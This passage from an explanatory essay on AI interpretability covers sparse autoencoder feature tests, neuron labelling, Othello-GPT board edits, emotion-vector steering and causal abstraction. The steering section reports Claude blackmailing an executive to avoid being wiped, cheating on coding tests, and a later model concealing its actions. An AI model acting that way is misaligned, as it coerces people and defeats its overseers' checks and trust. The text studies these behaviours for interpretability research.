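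Suppose that 300 of the features really vary with sentiment and the test detects 80% of them. The researcher will find 240 real relationships and about 1,620 false ones, so 87% of the discoveries will be false. Dividing the 5% threshold by the number of features would prevent nearly all false discoveries, but would also miss many weak but real relationships. A compromise is to limit the *false discovery rate*, the expected share of discoveries that are false.

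Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, did this with *knockoffs*. A knockoff is an artificial copy of a feature, designed to have the same correlations with the other features as the original. The method generates the knockoffs without using the sentiment labels, so they carry no information about sentiment beyond what the real features already provide. Enkhbayar took the 512 most active features from an autoencoder for Pythia-70M, a very small language model, and fitted one equation that predicted the sentiment of 4,096 sentences from film reviews using the features and their knockoffs together. Each feature's score is

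W = |weight of the feature| − |weight of its knockoff|.

A feature that adds nothing to the prediction is as likely to score below 0 as above it. The number of features that score −t or lower therefore estimates how many useless ones score t or higher. The method chooses the smallest t for which

(1 + number with W ≤ −t) / (number with W ≥ t) ≤ q,

where q is the false discovery rate that the researcher will accept. With q at 10%, the threshold was 0.158 and 129 features passed it. This means that at most 11 features can have scored −0.158 or lower, since 12/129 is just under 10% and 13/129 is just over.

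Enkhbayar infers that about 25% of the features carry information about sentiment and 75% do not. The 75% figure doesn't follow, because the method limits false discoveries but not missed ones. It may miss a feature because the feature's relationship with sentiment is weak, or because another feature already provides the same information. The limit on false discoveries also assumes that the knockoffs match the features' real distribution. Enkhbayar generated them from a normal distribution, but sparse features are exactly 0 on many inputs.

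Knockoffs account for chance and for the other features in the equation, but not for words in the text that correlate with sentiment. A feature that responds to the word "dull" would be correctly selected as one of the 129 even if it didn't represent sentiment. Enkhbayar describes the selected features as genuine computational patterns, but the method doesn't test whether Pythia uses them.

### Passages that should activate a feature

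The watermelon example shows why researchers should also check the cases that a feature misses. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) gave GPT-4.1-mini 15 passages that activated a feature and asked it to write ten similar ones. They did not include a label, so a bad label could not affect the result. A feature's *sensitivity* is the share of the new passages that activate it.

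They sampled 10,000 features from an autoencoder for Gemma 2 2B with about a million features. They could test only 2,061, because the rest were too rare or stopped responding when the passages were shortened. Of the 1,347 features with apparently excellent labels (interpretability scores of at least 0.9), 82 (about 6%) responded to at most half of the new passages they should have responded to, and 23 responded to at most a fifth. The figure for the whole autoencoder could be higher, since the filtering may have favoured simple features.

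To check whether low sensitivity was due to bad examples from GPT-4.1-mini, Tian and colleagues mixed passages that had failed to activate a feature with genuine activating passages and unrelated ones. People who didn't know which was which rated 79% of the failed passages as indistinguishable from the feature's usual examples, compared with 83% of the genuine ones. The features may still respond to a real difference that people can't see, but if so, the labels don't describe it.

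Average sensitivity was lower in autoencoders with more features. One known cause is *absorption*, in which a general feature stops responding to cases that a more specific one covers. A feature for mathematics may stay inactive on algebra because a separate algebra feature is active and the penalty in the loss discourages using both. A researcher who counted activations of the "mathematics" feature to measure how often a model was processing mathematics would then miss the cases involving algebra.

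### Changing one attribute of an image

Top examples can also mislead because properties occur together. A feature that seems to detect striped bellies might detect the kind of background on which striped birds usually appear. To separate such properties, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, edited photographs with an image generator, changing one attribute of a bird, such as its belly pattern, while keeping its pose and background the same. In a second set of pictures, they removed one kind of object from a busy scene.

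They first used ordinary photographs with human annotations to match features to attributes, then checked whether the matched features responded to the edits. For each edit, they measured how much more often the added attribute's features were active, and subtracted the same change for the removed attribute. Suppose an edit changes a solid belly to a striped one. If the "striped" features are active in 20% of the original pictures and 70% of the edited ones, and the "solid" features fall from 80% to 50%, the score is 0.5 − (−0.3) = 0.8.

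Trained autoencoders clearly scored above 0, while an untrained autoencoder and random activations scored close to 0. Two existing measures of whether features have a single meaning often gave similar scores to all of these, and a third gave the untrained autoencoder a higher score than the trained ones. The test therefore provides a score that depends on training, which is some of what Korznikov and colleagues found missing. It is also good evidence that some features respond to the attributes they are named after. But an untrained autoencoder is easier to beat than one in which training can still adjust the encoder or decoder. Klotz and colleagues also worked with images and at most 4,096 features.

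The test also found faulty labels that would have passed on correlation alone. As TopK autoencoders for birds got larger, their features matched the annotations better, up to about 2,048 features, but the features' responses to the edits peaked at a small size and then fell sharply. Having more features created more chances of a match, including with properties that merely accompanied the attribute.

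These edits change the picture rather than the model's internal state, so they can't establish that the model uses a feature. In *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) looked for evidence of use by removing features from Gemma 2 2B. In one task, the prompt assigned labels to groups of random words, and Gemma had to apply them. Hoang and colleagues selected nine TopK features that were active on nearly all examples of the task. On problems Gemma had originally solved, removing these features reduced accuracy from 100% to 18%, while removing nine control features with similar levels of activity left it at 94% on average. Removing the selected features reduced accuracy more than removing the controls in all 12 combinations of task and autoencoder, though in one the difference was only 95.7% against 98.3%.

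This is the strongest evidence here that autoencoders find something the model uses, but it is better evidence for the features than for their labels. Hoang and colleagues chose the features by their activity, and removing a single feature in different contexts seldom had a consistent effect on the output. A label may therefore accurately describe what activates a feature but give little idea of how the feature affects the output.

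### A return to single neurons

In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argued that researchers may have given up on neurons too soon. Cammarata helped make the cat-and-car neuron famous, and now thinks it detects a V shape common to cats' faces and the fronts of cars. According to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, the neuron also responds to pool tables, but not to a dobermann's face or a snail's shell. These cases are more informative than another list of top examples, because "animal faces" and "pointed shapes" predict different responses to a dobermann. According to Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*, Cammarata clarified in a later revision that the neuron still detects cats and cars, with the V shape as their common feature, so the shape alone may not be enough to activate it.

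Cammarata's broader theory is that a neuron starts with one meaning and then acquires related ones. One neuron that responded to "iy" came to respond to "diy" and then to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Another responded mostly to "pr", but also to strings of apparently random characters in web addresses. When Cammarata decoded the strings, they contained "pr" words. The label had predicted what the strings contained before Cammarata knew, which is better evidence than a description made to fit examples already seen.

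Cammarata used AI tools to examine a random sample of 500 neurons from GPT-2 XL, and judged that about 70% had one main meaning. In 2023, Cammarata could interpret only 1.7% of the same model's neurons. The AI blogger thezvi quotes another estimate in *I Can See Everything*, that about 90% of "neuron poles" in Alibaba's Qwen3-32B have one main job, 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. A pole is either the positive or the negative side of a neuron's activity, so a neuron with unrelated meanings on its two sides could count as two successes. For this and other reasons, the 1.7% and 90% figures are not directly comparable.

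The two figures for GPT-2 XL at least concern the same network, so the increase must come from better tools, a looser standard, or both. A sample of 500 gives a margin of error of about four percentage points, which is too small to explain the increase. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, thinks the standard is too loose and that several of the examples still look polysemantic, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*. One meaning Cammarata gives is a sense of righteousness when a bargain works better than the expensive alternative. A determined reader could probably make descriptions this elaborate fit many unrelated examples.

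Cammarata calls the Qwen audit preliminary and has promised a technical companion paper. An important control would be to mix the top examples of two randomly chosen neurons and give them to the same tools as if they came from a single neuron. If the tools often found "one main job" for the mixtures too, the 90% figure would mean very little. Random directions in the activations would be another baseline, as they are for autoencoders.

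*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, a November 2026 paper by Anthropic researchers, found that a neuron rarely contributes two unrelated concepts at once. This is related to Cammarata's claim but differs from it, since a neuron could stand for cats in one picture and cars in another without contributing both together.

If most neurons have one main meaning, superposition becomes a weaker reason for using autoencoders. Researchers who label neurons would also not have to assume that a second network found its features in the model rather than inventing them, because neurons are already part of the model. They would still have to test whether a neuron responds to everything its label covers, and what it does when it is active. Nanda also worries that a label may describe only part of a neuron's role and miss other parts, such as what it does in combination with other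 neurons. Cammarata expects a concept such as deception to involve many smaller parts, and recommends mapping the whole network before looking for it. If they are right, researchers would still have to work out how the neurons combine, even with a complete list of accurate labels.

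## Interventions and competing causal explanations

An accurate label for a neuron, like a successful probe, shows only that a network's activations contain some information. In their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) warn that researchers need to think carefully about what follows from this. Harding's test for use goes further by requiring researchers to change the activations and check whether the output changes as they expected.

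### Swapping one value in a small network

Suppose a network receives three inputs, a, b and c, each 0 or 1, and computes "(a and b) or c". It has three hidden units:

- h₁ = ReLU(a + b − 1)
- h₂ = c
- h₃ = ReLU(a + b − 1)

The output is 1 if h₁ + h₂ is greater than 0, and 0 otherwise. Both h₁ and h₃ equal 1 exactly when a and b are both 1, so a probe could read "a and b" perfectly from either. But h₃ has no connection to the output.

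An *interchange intervention* tells the two units apart by replacing a value from one run of the network with the value from another:

1. Run the network on a base input, such as a = 1, b = 0, c = 0. Here h₁ is 0 and the output is 0.
2. Run it on a source input, such as a = 1, b = 1, c = 0. Here h₁ is 1.
3. Run the base input again, but set h₁ to 1, its value in the source run. The output changes to 1.
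4. Make the same swap in the hypothesised algorithm. "a and b" becomes true, c is still false, and "true or false" is true, so the algorithm also gives 1.

The network and the algorithm agree. If we swap h₃ instead, the output stays at 0, and they disagree.

There are 64 ways to pair a base input with a source input. The share of swaps after which the network gives the same output as the algorithm is its *interchange-intervention accuracy*. This is 100% for h₁. It is 81% for h₃, even though h₃ has no effect on the output, because the algorithm predicts a change in only 12 of the 64 cases and swapping h₃ gives the wrong output only in those 12. A high score therefore means little unless we know what an irrelevant unit would score.

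Swaps can also distinguish between algorithms that behave identically. "(a or c) and (b or c)" gives the same answer as "(a and b) or c" for all eight inputs, so the network's ordinary outputs cannot show which one it uses. But if h₁ stood for "a or c", swapping it should have different effects, and the network would match those predicted effects in only 44 of 64 cases. Quine's two Danish schools could not provide this kind of evidence, since all their pupils spoke alike.

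### Editing an Othello board

The best-known intervention on a trained model involves Othello, a game in which two players place black and white discs on an 8 × 8 board. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a line between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. A player must therefore know the colours of the discs on the board to tell which moves are legal.

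*Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) trained an eight-layer transformer on 20 million Othello games made up of random legal moves. The model received each game as a list of symbols, one per move, with no information about the board or the rules. On new games, its top prediction was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training. Another run removed from the training data every game that began with a particular one of the four possible opening moves. The error rate was still 0.02%, so the model can't simply have memorised sequences.

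They then trained probes to read from the activations whether each tile was black, white or empty. Linear probes were wrong at least 20% of the time. Probes with a hidden layer were wrong only 1.7% of the time on activations from the best layer, compared with about 26% for the same kind of probe on an untrained network.

To test whether the model used this information, they gave it part of a game and chose one tile, such as E6, which held a white disc. They adjusted the activations in small steps until the probe's output for that tile changed from white to black. They repeated this in each of the later layers, because otherwise the model could restore the original board from its unedited record of earlier moves. They then compared the model's top predictions with the legal moves on the edited board, counting the illegal moves it included and the legal moves it left out.

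Across 1,000 edits, the model made an average of 0.12 errors, compared with 2.68 by the same standard without the edit. In another 1,000 cases, where no sequence of legal moves could produce the edited board, it averaged 0.06 errors, compared with 2.59 without the edit. These impossible boards are the strongest part of the evidence, because it is hard to think of a surrogate for the board that would lead the model to the right moves in positions that never occur in the game.

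Some of the edits might still have affected the output without passing through anything like a board, because a flexible probe gives the researcher many ways to change the activations. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) removed much of this doubt in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*. They found that the model represents discs as "mine" or "yours" from the point of view of the player about to move, rather than as black or white. Linear probes for colour reached an accuracy of only 75%, while linear probes for "mine", "yours" and "empty" reached 99.6%. Earlier linear probes had done poorly because they tested for colour, which depends on both whose disc it is and whose turn it is, and a linear probe can't combine the two.

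A single vector was enough to edit the board when it represented the right property. Adding the "mine" direction for a tile turned an opponent's disc into the player's own and left an average of 0.10 errors, compared with 2.72 without an edit. Adding the "empty" direction erased a disc and left 0.02 errors.

Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on the game and found that they learned very similar board features. They consider this much stronger evidence than the earlier work. The similarity shows that the features are not peculiar to one network, but it is still a correlation. The experiments that edit board features give more direct evidence about whether a model uses them.

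### How the model works out the board

The edits show that the board affects the model's moves, but not that every move depends on it. Nanda and colleagues looked for the earliest layer at which their probes could read the whole board correctly, and the earliest at which the model had settled on the right moves. From about the middle of the game, the model sometimes settled on the moves before the probes could read the whole board, and this became more common towards the end. By then most of the board is full and many of the remaining tiles are legal moves, so a simpler rule may be enough. Yet edits to the board still worked in 1,000 late positions, with 0.112 errors on average, so the model seems to use both the board and a shortcut.

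Othello-GPT's method of calculating the board may be less general than the board representation it produces. A person would update the position after each move, but Nanda and colleagues point out that a transformer would need about 60 layers to do this for a whole game, and Othello-GPT has eight. Analysis of its neurons suggests that it relies instead on many local rules. For example, one neuron activates when a player has just moved to A4 and there are already discs on B4 and C4, and shifts the model's representation of B4, C4 and D4 towards "yours". This rule is sometimes wrong because it ignores who owns the discs on B4 and C4, and later layers have to correct it. It also applies only to that part of the board, so the same pattern one row up needs another rule.

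Other neurons respond to arrangements of discs that make a particular move legal. Researchers found 610 of these that were almost perfectly accurate, but switching off one in the middle layers lowered the probability of its move by only about 1.5% on average. Some neurons respond mainly to how many moves the players have made, which is useful because corners and edges are rarely legal moves early in the game. These results suggest that a model can use an abstraction, the state of the board, without having learned a general rule for how moves change it, though they don't rule out a more compact procedure elsewhere in the network.

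Vafa and colleagues found that an Othello model tended to confuse boards with the same legal moves when it learned new tasks. This doesn't conflict with the results of the edits, because the edits measure how a model uses the board to predict moves.

### Steering with emotion vectors

Researchers can't edit "desperation" in a large language model as precisely as they can edit a disc on a board, because no rule specifies what the model should do afterwards. They can still add a direction to the model's activations, a method called *steering*, and see what changes.

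Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) did this with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in Anthropic's *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*. They made a vector for each emotion from the model's average activations on stories it wrote about that emotion, then removed from the vectors the directions along which activations varied most in neutral text.

To compare these vectors with the model's preferences, they asked it to choose between 64 activities, two at a time. They used its choices to give each activity an Elo score, the rating used in chess. Activation of the "blissful" vector correlated with these scores at 0.71, and activation of the "hostile" vector at −0.74. They then added a vector while the model read half of the activities. Adding "blissful" raised the scores of those activities by 212 points on average, and adding "hostile" lowered them by 303. On the usual Elo scale,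 an activity that had won half of its comparisons would then win about 77% or 15% of them, respectively.

Steering also had large effects on other behaviour. In one test, Claude played an email assistant that was about to be wiped and had learned that the executive responsible was having an affair. When the researchers added the "desperate" vector at 5% of the usual size of the activations, the model blackmailed the executive in 72% of trials. It never did so when they subtracted that vector or added "calm". In another test, the model had to write code for a task whose tests could not all be passed without cheating. The share of attempts in which it cheated rose from about 5% with strong steering against "desperate" to about 70% with strong steering towards it.

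Changing the vectors changes what the model does, so they are not just a by-product of reading emotional text. Decoding alone could not have established this. It is harder to tell whether the effect comes from emotion concepts, because adding a vector also moves the activations along every other direction that overlaps with it. Suppose that the model's preferences depend only on how harmless an activity seems, and that the "blissful" vector has a cosine of 0.6 with the direction for harmlessness. Adding a "blissful" vector of length 0.5 would then also move the activations 0.3 along the harmlessness direction, which would change the preference even though bliss itself has no effect on it.

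The same problem affects one of the study's most striking results. Across 35 emotions, the correlation between a vector's activity and the Elo scores predicted how much steering with that vector changed the scores (r = 0.85). But if preferences depended on a single direction that the emotion vectors shared to different degrees, the vectors with the largest share would tend to have both the highest correlations and the largest effects. A surrogate can therefore pass both decoding and intervention tests. Similarly, on one causal-editing test, Korznikov and colleagues' partly random autoencoders did about as well as fully trained ones.

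Peiris (2026), in *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?*, proposes that emotion vectors may pick up the model's representations of situations, such as having few options left or being watched, rather than emotions. This could happen because people use emotional language to describe such situations. Someone with no options left, for example, is often desperate. When a model finds a way to cheat, its "desperate" vector becomes less active, but the model also has a new option, so the drop could reflect the changed situation.

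The emotion vectors respond to more than vocabulary. For example, when a user mentions taking Tylenol for back pain, the vectors' activity changes with the dose, though almost all the words stay the same. But a dangerous dose is also a different situation from a safe one, so this result doesn't help decide between the two explanations.

Peiris also points out that steering towards "desperate" made the model cheat more without making its text look desperate. Steering away from "calm" also made it cheat more, but its text was visibly agitated. Peiris argues that real desperation should have been visible in both cases. This is weak evidence, because an internal state could affect a decision without affecting the tone, and in the blackmail test, steering towards "desperate" did make the model's reasoning more frantic. The results from Claude Mythos Preview, a later model, are harder to explain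 in terms of emotions. Negative emotion vectors made destructive actions less likely, but so did a vector for perfectionism, which is a personality trait. Both kinds of vector might simply make the model respond as if the situation calls for care.

Peiris suggests applying the emotion vectors to cases where Mythos Preview concealed what it had done, which Anthropic had analysed with sparse autoencoder features. If the concealment features were active and the emotion vectors were not, the vectors would be missing something important. That would be useful to know for monitoring, but it wouldn't show whether desperation causes cheating. A more direct test would use stories that separate desperation from having no options left, with calm characters who have run out of options and desperate ones who still have several. Researchers could then steer with a vector for each and see which leads to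 more cheating.

### Matching a whole algorithm

Steering tests one direction at a time, but researchers often want to know whether a network follows a whole algorithm. *Causal abstraction* makes this precise. An algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if we can translate the network's internal states into the algorithm's variables so that corresponding changes have corresponding effects. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, write the condition as

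τ(Run(Lᵢ)) = Run(H_ω(i)).

Here L is the network, H is the algorithm, i is a change to the network, ω(i) is the corresponding change to the algorithm, and τ translates the network's states into the algorithm's. Running the changed network and then translating the result must give the same answer as running the changed algorithm. In the earlier example, "(a and b) or c" meets this condition if h₁ stands for "a and b".

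The main example is the *hierarchical equality task*. The input is two pairs of objects, and the answer is "yes" if the objects match in both pairs or in neither. A pair of circles and a pair of squares get a "yes", and so do a circle with a square and a star with a moon. Psychologists use the task to test abstract thought because it requires judging a relation between relations. People and chimpanzees can do it, but pigeons have not managed to. A natural algorithm checks whether each pair matches, then compares the two answers.

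Geiger and colleagues built a small network by hand that follows this algorithm. If numbers x₁ and x₂ stand for the first pair, two of its hidden units are

- h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)
- h₂ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁)

h₁ and h₂ are both 0 when the objects in the first pair match, and exactly one is positive when they don't, so together they represent whether the first pair matches. If both pairs match in the base input, the answer is "yes". When we replace h₁ and h₂ with their values from an input whose first pair differs, the network should answer "no", as the algorithm does when we make the same change.

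Trained networks rarely store each of an algorithm's variables in a separate activation. Suppose the algorithm's variables are p and q, but the network's two activations are u = p + q and v = p − q. For a base input with p = 0 and q = 1, u is 1 and v is −1. For a source input with p = 1 and q = 0, both are 1. Replacing the base's u with the source's changes nothing, and replacing v changes both p and q. To change only p, a researcher has to convert the activations back into p and q, replace the base's p with the source's, and convert the result into new activations, u = 2 and v = 0.

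*Distributed alignment search* looks for such a conversion automatically. It trains a rotation of the activations so that swapping some of the rotated values has the effects the algorithm predicts. In earlier work on a network trained on hierarchical equality, Atticus Geiger and others found no groups of individual neurons that matched the algorithm's variables, but they found a match after rotating the activations.

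### Many explanations of one network

A match would be more informative if only one algorithm could pass the test. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) checked whether only one could, using networks small enough to search exhaustively. One network had two hidden layers of three units each and computed "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true.

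They first looked for *circuits*, parts of the network that give the right answers when everything else is removed, and found 85 with perfect accuracy. They then tried to interpret the units in each circuit as logic gates, such as "and" or "or", consistent with the activations. Each circuit had about 536 such interpretations on average, for a total of 45,543.

They also worked in the other direction, starting with an algorithm and using interchange interventions to look for it in the network. There are many ways to compute "exclusive or", such as "(a or b) and not (a and b)" and "(a and not b) or (b and not a)". They tested just two algorithms and found 159 ways to match them to the network perfectly, with at least one for each algorithm. Anderson had argued that we could not tell from behaviour how the mind represents an image. Here, even with perfect scores on swaps inside the network,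 they could not tell which algorithm it used.

The problem got worse in larger networks. As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect matches to an algorithm rose from 8 to 3,700. No network had only one circuit interpretation.

These counts overstate the disagreement in one respect, because Méloux and colleagues count the same algorithm in two places as two incompatible explanations. Someone who only wants to know which algorithm the network uses might not care where it is. "Exclusive or" is also extremely simple, with four possible inputs apart from some added noise, so an explanation has few chances to fail. When Méloux and colleagues trained networks on several logic gates at once, the number of explanations fell as they added gates, up to four, but did not fall significantly after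 that.

It is less clear what happens in realistic networks, where nobody can list all the explanations. Méloux and colleagues trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers, the only part they searched. The problem can therefore persist with more complicated data, but those layers had only three units each.

### Mappings that do the work

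Distributed alignment search uses rotations, but the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require them. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved a more general result, that if researchers may use any reversible mapping, however complicated, any algorithm for a task matches any network that solves it, given some fairly mild assumptions. The main ones are that each layer keeps all the information about the input, that for every possible output each layer has some state that can produce it, and that the network is large enough for the algorithm's variables to fit.

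Roughly, this happens because the mapping can do the algorithm's computation itself. If every internal state identifies the input that produced it, a complicated enough mapping can recover the input and calculate the algorithm's variables from it. After a swap, it can produce a state that makes the network give whatever answer the algorithm predicts. The swaps then succeed, but we learn very little from them about how the network normally reaches its answers.

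Sutter and colleagues also tested how easily such mappings could be learned. On hierarchical equality, rotations matched the algorithm much less well in the third layer than in earlier ones, which might mean that the separate answers for each pair are no longer available there. With a flexible nonlinear mapping, the match was nearly perfect in every layer. Even a network with random weights reached an interchange-intervention accuracy of over 80%.

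Sutter and colleagues found something similar in language models. In one task, a model is given a text in which Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it to someone, and it must supply the name "Juana". The algorithm checks whether the names come in the order ABAB or ABBA and picks the other person. With nonlinear mappings, they matched this algorithm almost perfectly to Pythia models with random weights, which could not do the task at all. With rotations, the match was nearly perfect only in the fully trained model, and it improved roughly in step with the model's accuracy.

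Random networks serve the same purpose here as Hewitt and Liang's control tasks did for probes. If a method finds the algorithm in a network that has learned nothing, finding it in a trained network is not evidence that the network learned it.

### Choosing between explanations

One response is to allow only simple mappings, usually linear ones. These are convenient, and later layers can easily read linearly encoded information. Geiger and colleagues knew of no causal variable with a nonlinear representation in a pretrained large language model. The history of the Othello model also supports looking hard for a linear representation first. But small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences use nonlinear representations, so a strict linear rule would miss some real variables. The rule also would not solve the problem that Méloux and colleagues found, because their circuit interpretations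 already assigned each logic gate to a single unit. They doubt that choosing the simplest explanation would help much, since two quite different explanations may differ in size by only one unit.

Geiger and colleagues prefer to judge an explanation by what it can predict. They accept that a network implements any algorithm that matches it, even through a strange mapping, because the mapping gives researchers a way to control the network. But they deny that every such match is a good explanation. Suppose a child solves the hierarchical equality task with shapes and faces. If the child has learned the general algorithm, the same steps should work with arrows that point up or down. An explanation of a network should likewise predict what the network will do with kinds of input that the researchers did not use to find the mapping.

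This is a real test only if the new inputs differ enough from those used to train the mapping. Sutter and colleagues measured accuracy on examples held out of the mapping's training, and random networks still did well. Their proof guarantees only that a perfect mapping exists, not that anyone could learn it from limited data or that it would work on new inputs. For the task with names, researchers could train the mapping on some names and sentence patterns and test it on others. Geiger and colleagues cite encouraging evidence that, with linear mappings, finding an algorithm's variables in a model helped to predict whether the model would answer correctly on unfamiliar versions of a task.

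Another option is to accept that a network has several valid explanations. Méloux and colleagues compare this to classical mechanics, which physicists can formulate in two ways that posit different underlying quantities but make identical predictions. An engineer who wants to stop a model from cheating may need only an explanation that lets them predict and control the cheating. Someone who wants to know whether the model has learned a particular abstraction has to look at what the valid explanations have in common. If all of them include a variable for "the first pair match", their other differences matter little. If only some of them do, the tests have not yet shown that the network uses that variable.
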